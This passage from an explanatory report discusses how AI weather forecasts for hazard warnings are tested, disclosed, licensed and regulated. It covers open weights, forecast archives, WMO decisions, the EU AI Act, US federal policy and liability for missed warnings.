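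The Hurricane Center's results suggest that observations may improve forecasts. In the Atlantic in 2021–2025, its track forecasts were more accurate at every lead time when US coastal watches or warnings were in effect, and its wind forecasts were more accurate three to five days ahead. Cangialosi and colleagues believe this is because more data are available in those cases, for instance from aircraft. This is plausible, but storms near the US coast may also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the flights.

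If a service closes the only weather station in a region, it may start judging its forecasts against a model's estimate of the weather there. A forecast from a similar model tends to match that estimate, so the measured error could fall even as the forecasts get worse.

Before closing a station or cancelling observation flights, a service can run a *data-denial experiment*. It reruns past forecasts without those observations, then checks both versions against readings that neither used to measure how much worse the forecasts become. Each run takes little computing time with an AI model. The experiment will underestimate the loss if the observations also help to train future models. A service should therefore protect a core set of stations from cuts and keep some of their readings out of training, so that it can tell whether its forecasts are improving.

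## Disclosure of methods, standards and national policy

A weather service can learn from its errors in private, but outsiders can check its work only if the service, or the company that built its model, publishes something they can test. Regulators also need such tests, because a developer's own accuracy figures are a poor basis for setting requirements for warning systems.

### What developers and agencies can publish

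Developers call a model "open" after publishing very different things. *Open weights* means they have published the numbers the model learned in training, so other people can run it. They may still withhold the training data or the model's recent forecasts.

| Disclosure | What an outsider can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the method | Whether the developer's test was fair, such as which storms it counted | Whether the software matches the description |
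| Training data and their dates | Leakage, and regions with few observations | What the model learned from the data |
| Code | Faults in the steps around the model, such as a cyclone tracker | What the model learned from the data |
| Weights | Forecasts for any date with suitable starting data | What the developer issued on the day |
| Archive of issued forecasts | The accuracy of what people saw | Why a forecast was wrong |
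| Error records | False alarms, outages and faults | Failures that nobody recorded |
| Use by agencies | Which warnings AI helped to produce | Whether the AI improved them |

A researcher in Fiji who has a model's weights can run it on local cyclones that its developer didn't think to test. But to judge the forecasts people used at the time, the researcher needs an archive, because a rerun doesn't show what forecasters saw. Google replaced the tracker in its cyclone model in September 2025, so a rerun of that August's storms would look better than the original forecasts. Open archives also allow outsiders to correct a published finding, as they did in the dispute over record-breaking extremes.

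ECMWF's archive of AIFS forecasts begins in February 2024 for the single forecast and in July 2025 for the ensemble. That is plenty for testing forecasts of ordinary weather but not of rare floods. Suppose a researcher feeds the ensemble's rainfall forecasts into a flood model and checks the results at 100 river gauges, each with a one-in-ten chance of a flood in any year. By December 2026 the researcher would have about 14 floods to test against.

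### The release of WeatherNext

On 6 August 2026, Google DeepMind released the code and weights of WeatherNext Cyclones and of WeatherNext 2, a later update. The licence for the company's earlier weather model weights ruled out commercial use, according to van Weelie's *Google DeepMind open sources WeatherNext 2 and WeatherNext Cyclones* (2026).

The new terms are much looser. Google licenses the code under Apache 2.0 and the other materials under CC BY 4.0, which both let anyone use, change and sell the work if they keep the required notices and credits. A national service could therefore build a forecasting product on WeatherNext without paying Google or asking permission.

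A third-party copy on Hugging Face lists 183.8 million parameters for the full-size model and includes four separately trained versions. At four bytes per parameter, all four would take up about 3 gigabytes, so storage is not an obstacle. A compact version runs on a single Google chip in a free online notebook.

A service that downloads the weights still needs starting data. Google tuned this version to start from ECMWF's operational analysis, so the service would either depend on ECMWF for daily data or have to retest the model with another centre's analysis.

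The weights learned from data through 2024, so to avoid leakage outsiders should test them only on weather from 2025 onwards.

Google describes WeatherNext as experimental, offers no warranty, and tells users never to rely on it as their only source where life and property are at risk.

Different terms cover the forecasts that Google produces itself. Anyone may reuse a forecast under CC BY 4.0 once the time it describes is at least an hour in the past. Google applies separate terms to forecasts for more recent or future times. The waiting period was 48 hours in Google's *GDM Real-Time Weather Forecasting Experimental Data Terms of Use* (2025). Outsiders can therefore check the accuracy of the forecasts almost immediately, but they must accept Google's conditions to relay them live. Google also forbids customers who run the models on its cloud from using them to develop a competing product,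 a restriction that the open licences on the downloaded weights do not contain.

### ECMWF's open data and China's language model

ECMWF publishes its AI forecasts free in real time, and companies may redistribute and sell them if they credit the centre. According to ECMWF's *Open Data Roadmap*, the whole real-time catalogue came under an open licence on 1 October 2025, although the centre may still charge for delivering part of it.

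In March 2026 the centre also released OpenIFS, a version of its physics-based model for outside users, under the Apache 2.0 licence (ECMWF, *OpenIFS model now available for all under open-source Apache 2.0 licence*, 2026). Researchers can now run an AI model and a physics-based one from the same starting point and compare them. OpenIFS doesn't include the software that turns observations into an analysis, so outsiders still can't use it to reproduce that step.

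Free data can also be slow to arrive when demand is high. ECMWF warns that its open-data server can reach capacity at peak times and recommends other platforms that carry the same data. A service that relies on the free feed should arrange a second source before the cyclone season.

In July 2026 the China Meteorological Administration launched an open-source initiative for Fenghe, a language model that answers questions about the weather and its risks. Xinhua's *China launches global open-source initiative for AI weather model* (2026) reports that developers trained it on 50 million tokens, or fragments of words, from weather services. That is far too little text to train a capable language model from scratch, so they probably adapted an existing one. An international version, in Chinese and English, is part of the UN's Early Warnings for All programme.

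Even if Fenghe's code were open, someone would still have to ask it hundreds of questions during real warnings and compare the answers with the official text to find out whether it is safe to use in an emergency. Xinhua reports no such test.

### Objections to publishing

Companies spend heavily on training, and one that gives away its model may find it harder to sell forecasts. Google partly addresses this by releasing the weights and past forecasts while restricting its live feed. A company that won't release weights could still publish its past forecasts, so that others could check the model's accuracy without learning how it works. This carries some commercial risk, because a rival could use a large archive to train an imitation. But a government that buys a model for public warnings can make an archive a condition of the contract, and it probably should, because otherwise only the seller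 can tell whether the model works.

Publishing a weather model's weights makes it easier to design attacks that cause false forecasts. Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) showed in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* that altering less than 0.1% of the measurements that GenCast, an AI weather model, starts from could make it predict a hurricane or heatwave that wasn't coming. The alterations looked like ordinary noise.

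They also allowed independent researchers to find the weakness and weather services to start working on defences. A real attacker would have to corrupt observations on their way to a forecasting centre, which is much harder than downloading a model. A forecaster who compared the resulting forecast with observations the attacker hadn't touched would have some chance of noticing.

Open weights also let anyone publish a frightening map, which could undermine the single official voice. Google DeepMind's announcement ends by referring readers to their national weather service, but the open licences don't require apps built on the weights to display official warnings. Keeping weights secret would do little to solve the problem, since people already invent alerts without any weather model. Rules on how apps display forecasts would address it more directly.

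These objections are weak when applied to error records, because a list of false alarms and outages is of little use to a competitor or an attacker. Agencies could start by publishing these records.

### From publication to rule

Evidence usually becomes a rule in stages. Someone publishes a method, outsiders test it, and an expert group reviews the results and writes guidance. An international body may turn the guidance into a standard or regulation, which governments then write into national law. Later experience should lead to revisions. The Common Alerting Protocol has gone through all these stages, and AI for hazard warnings is roughly halfway through them.

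| Stage | Common Alerting Protocol | AI for hazard warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | A US government report called for a standard way to relay warnings in 2000 | Papers, weights and forecast archives |
| Outside test | Field trials in the early 2000s | Real-time trials and independent rescoring |
| Expert group | Emergency managers and technical specialists drafted the format | UN focus group, from 2020 |
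| Guidance or standard | The standards body OASIS adopted it in 2004, and ITU in 2007 | Technical report, 2025 |
| Binding rule | US broadcasters had to be able to receive it by 2012 | General AI laws that mostly do not mention warnings |
| Revision | Version 1.2 in 2010, after a request for users' comments | Too early |

The protocol had an advantage because a message format can stay the same for years, while an AI model may be out of date before an expert group finishes discussing it.

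### The UN focus group and its successor

In December 2020 ITU set up the Focus Group on AI for Natural Disaster Management with the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme. The group was to do preliminary work on best practices in data, modelling and communication, with a technical report on each. The communication report, dated September 2025, draws on 27 use cases covering hazards from avalanches to desert locusts.

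The report is informative and contains no mandatory provisions, so a weather service can't violate it and a court would have no reason to treat it as law. ITU specifies that its formal standards, called Recommendations, should cite the report only in their bibliographies. A Recommendation would have more authority because it can set out exactly what a product must do to comply, but it is also voluntary until a government writes it into law or a buyer puts it into a contract.

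The report's literature survey shows how slow this route can be. It covers 590 articles published from 2018 to 2021, before ChatGPT and before AI models began to rival the best physics-based forecasts. Officials who read the report in 2026 could still follow its advice to involve local communities in designing alerts, but they would learn little from the survey about the models available.

An expert group can partly avoid this problem by writing requirements for tests rather than for models. For example, a requirement to publish hit rates and false alarm ratios for each region, with the number of events, would have been good advice in 2021 and still is.

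The group's successor is the Global Initiative on Resilience to Natural Hazards through AI Solutions. The UN climate convention and the Universal Postal Union have joined the three original partners, according to ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact*. The initiative held its third meeting in Brussels on 12 December 2025, a day after a workshop with civil protection authorities, companies and researchers. WMO's *Fostering global cooperation on AI for early warning systems* (2026) describes support for developing standards and governance frameworks but doesn't announce an adopted standard.

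### The World Meteorological Congress of October 2025

WMO can go further than a focus group because its members are the states and territories that run weather services. WMO's *World Meteorological Congress endorses actions to promote AI for forecasts and warnings* (2025) reports three relevant decisions from the Congress's extraordinary session in October 2025.

The World Meteorological Congress called on governments, companies and universities to work together on AI for forecasting. In the text, which WMO (2025) published that November, the Congress favoured open data and open-source tools and asked for ethical frameworks that cover intellectual property and responsible use. It also insisted that AI must complement existing forecasting methods, not replace them.

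Congress also resolved to build AI into the network of centres that supply forecasts to WMO's members, and to write a new strategy for that network. The resolution acknowledges that AI still has considerable difficulty forecasting local high-impact weather and rivers, and calls for testing and demonstration before operational use.

The third decision was to approve new technical regulations on early warning services. These are meant to ensure that national law supports the role of national meteorological and hydrological services in issuing authoritative warnings.

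The technical regulations are the closest of the three to binding law. Under WMO's founding convention, members must do their utmost to carry out Congress decisions, and a member that can't follow a technical resolution must explain why. WMO can't fine a member or overrule its parliament, so the regulations take full effect only when governments write them into national law.

The regulations concern who may issue authoritative warnings, while the AI resolutions concern how to make forecasts. WMO's summary mentions no minimum accuracy or required test for AI models. A national service could have sole authority to issue warnings and still base them on a model that nobody had tested locally.

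Lack of money is another obstacle. Congress asked WMO bodies to do more to help poorer countries use AI. It also requested a task force to revise WMO's plans for 2026 and 2027 because the organisation was short of cash.

Since then, the clearest progress has been in pilots and consultation. A Joint Advisory Group oversees AI work across WMO. In May 2026, WMO began a five-year project, with South Korean funding, to strengthen flood forecasting in selected countries, partly with AI. It also consulted weather services in developing countries about trust, control of data and the role of companies before a UN meeting on AI governance. WMO and ECMWF are developing AI Weather Quest, an open competition that uses a common framework to score forecasts made weeks to months ahead. The competition may contribute more to future rules than another statement of principles because it produces comparable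 evidence.

### Whether the EU AI Act covers hazard warnings

The EU's AI Act imposes its heaviest duties, short of a ban, on systems it classes as *high-risk*. Their developers must manage risks, keep records, document the system and design it so that people can oversee it. A system can be classed as high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a machine, or because its purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act.

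That list covers eight areas, including critical infrastructure, essential public services and law enforcement. Weather forecasting and public warnings are not among them. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treats the listed uses as exhaustive, so a regulator can't add hazard warnings just because errors in them are dangerous.

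Some neighbouring uses are on the list. The table gives the likely result under the draft guidelines and the Act's text.

| Use of AI | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Forecasting a cyclone or river flood for a weather service | Probably not |
| Drafting or translating a public warning | Probably not |
| Using water levels to manage locks for road traffic when floods threaten | Yes, if a designated critical entity uses it |
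| Predicting a sewage overflow that affects drinking water | Yes, if a designated critical entity uses it |
| Ranking emergency calls, or deciding where to send fire crews first | Yes |
| Deciding which individuals qualify for essential public aid after a flood | Yes, in most cases |

For infrastructure, the European Commission tests whether the AI directly protects the installation from physical harm, so software that only informs people does not count. Its online examples apply this test strictly. A system that forecasts imbalances in an electricity grid is not high-risk, even though an error could disrupt supply, because Commission staff see no direct link between the system and the potential harm.

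Oddly, a model that predicts a sewage overflow may have to meet all the high-risk duties, while one that predicts a river flood in the same town does not, even though the flood could kill far more people. The best argument for this distinction is that flood forecasts usually pass through a forecaster and an official before they reach the public. This argument is weaker when a company shows its forecast directly to residents.

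Emergency dispatch is easier to classify. *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services*, from the European Emergency Number Association (EENA), quotes the AI Act entry covering systems that classify emergency calls or set priorities for sending first responders. Wildfire camera software is a borderline case. It is probably covered if it decides which fire gets the first engine, but probably not if it only flags smoke for an analyst.

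The Commission's draft treats human oversight as a duty that follows from high-risk classification, so a developer can't avoid that classification simply by adding a human reviewer. The Act's article on oversight also names automation bias and requires that the people overseeing a system be able to stay aware of this bias.

A disclaimer is not enough either. GeoAI and the Law, a newsletter by the lawyer Kevin Pomfret, explains that a system's purpose depends on how the developer presents it across all its materials. If a company advertises a flood model for operating locks, excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service does not change that purpose.

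The Act's disclosure rule for AI-generated text may matter more to warning services. Anyone who publishes such text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI produced it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A European weather service would probably have to label machine-translated warnings unless its forecasters had checked each translation.

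### When the EU duties apply

The high-risk duties for Annex III were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*, by the law firm Cooley, reports that the amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms the Annex III date.

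The classification guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the law. National authorities will probably still use the guidelines as a starting point. The Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*.

The European Commission must regularly consider whether the Act's list needs changing, as it does in its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*. It can add uses that meet the Act's conditions without a new law. Anyone who wants flood forecasts on the list would need evidence of harm, such as a documented case in which an untested AI forecast led people to stay in danger. Without public error records, the Commission may never see that evidence.

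### Federal rules in the United States

The United States has no general law like the AI Act. Federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. Under the memorandum, AI is *high-impact* if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect matters such as health, safety or critical infrastructure. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their effects, monitor them, train their operators and provide human oversight. They had a year to comply.

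How the policy applies to the National Weather Service depends largely on the words "principal basis". A hurricane specialist who weighs Google's model against many others is not relying mainly on any one of them. An urgent warning machine-translated into Spanish and issued without review is more likely to qualify, because readers who know no English have only the translation to rely on.

This test could cover more of the warning chain than the EU list does, because it is based on a decision's effect rather than its sector. But it binds only federal agencies, not a company that shows its own flood forecasts to the public or a county emergency manager who uses a chatbot.

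Agencies must also publish a yearly inventory of how they use AI. The Weather Service is part of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, whose entries appear in the Commerce Department's inventory. An inventory lets outsiders learn that a system exists and ask questions about it, but it doesn't show how well the system works. For example, the lack of measurable performance goals for the Weather Service's translation project came to light through a government audit. An inventory is also unlikely to include one-off uses by a single office, such as the Missoula office's use of an image generator.

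### Rules and resources in India and Malawi

India has less money per person for warnings than the EU or the United States, and more people exposed to floods. Its Disaster Management Act of 2005 doesn't mention AI, but two of its provisions affect liability for warnings. Section 54 makes spreading a false warning that causes panic a crime, with up to a year in prison. Section 74 protects government officials from legal action over warnings they issue in their official capacity.

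Together, these provisions strongly favour warnings from a single official source. If an AI model predicts a flood that doesn't come, an official who sent out the warning is protected, but a start-up that sent the same warning might have to defend itself in court. A judge would presumably consider whether the start-up had acted honestly. Neither section requires anyone to test the model first.

In poorer countries, access to a good model may matter more than rules about its use. Malawi's forecasters are testing a Norwegian AI model that the country could not easily have developed itself. WMO reported in October 2025 that the pilot had improved forecasts, though its announcement gave no figures.

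Dependence on a foreign partner is the obvious risk. If a company withdraws a model that runs only on its own servers, the national service loses the model's forecasts and the benefit of its local tests. If the service has the weights and a licence that allows continued use, it can keep running the version it tested. It would still need starting data, electricity and trained staff, which an open licence does not provide.

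### Who is liable for a wrong or missing warning

Governments often have strong protection against lawsuits. US law, for example, bars claims over federal decisions that involve policy judgement. In November 1980 an unexpectedly violent storm killed fishermen on Georges Bank, off New England, while a weather buoy in the area was not working properly. Their families sued and won damages at trial. A federal appeals court overturned the award in 1986, in *Brown v. United States*, ruling that the government's choices about running the buoy were protected. The same reasoning might well protect a decision to rely on an AI model.

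Statute also protects phone companies that take part in the US alert system, if they meet their obligations. Individual scientists and officials can be more exposed legally, since they may face criminal proceedings, as in L'Aquila and Valencia.

A developer's liability is less settled. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, counts software, including AI, as a product. It bars companies from using contract terms such as "as is" to avoid liability to an injured person. But the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, and its preamble states that information is not a product. If a flood forecast is wrong, a court may have to decide whether the software was defective or only the information was wrong.

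Proof is also difficult because claimants in many civil cases must show that a correct warning would more likely than not have prevented the harm. In the earlier example of 1,000 households, even a household certain to receive the warning had only a 45% chance of believing it and getting out in time. Each household's claim might fail for that reason, although a working warning system would have got hundreds of households to safety. A household could strengthen its claim by showing that it had a car and had left promptly during earlier floods.

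The records that help outsiders check a model would also be useful in court. A log of the forecast, the model version and the time of each decision can show whether the forecast was wrong, the official was slow or the warning was never sent. Agencies may hesitate to keep such logs because the logs could be used against them. A law could reduce that reluctance by protecting staff who report honest mistakes while still allowing claims against the institution.

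Liability can also distort warnings. If courts punish misses but never false alarms, a cautious official will warn too often. India's immunity for officials avoids that pressure, but it leaves victims with little recourse and removes one reason to be careful. Publishing the findings of an independent review after every serious miss could restore some of that care without threatening forecasters with prison.

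### How the Joplin tornado changed US warnings

The best-documented changes to warning policy predate the current AI models. On 22 May 2011 a tornado killed about 160 people in Joplin, Missouri, even though the National Weather Service had issued a warning and sirens had sounded. A Weather Service team interviewed nearly 100 people there and found that most residents had looked for confirmation instead of taking shelter at the first warning. Many had heard the sirens so often that they took little notice.

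The team recommended making warnings of exceptional danger stand out from routine alerts. In 2012 five offices in Kansas and Missouri began testing *impact-based warnings*, which describe the expected damage and mark the worst storms with special labels. The Weather Service later extended the system across the country and to other hazards.

The same approach produced the flash flood warning levels that now determine which warnings reach phones, so interviews after a tornado in Missouri helped shape the rule forecasters in Texas were using in July 2025. Nobody can say precisely how many lives the change has saved, because the Weather Service did not withhold the new warnings from randomly chosen places.

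The AI rules are too new to have been corrected in this way. When the Hurricane Center added Google's model to some of its blends, it made an operating decision and did not change a standard. The EU's high-risk duties for Annex III uses will not apply for another year. To learn from AI failures as the Weather Service learned from Joplin, regulators will need someone to interview the people who received the warnings, and those who didn't, soon after each event.
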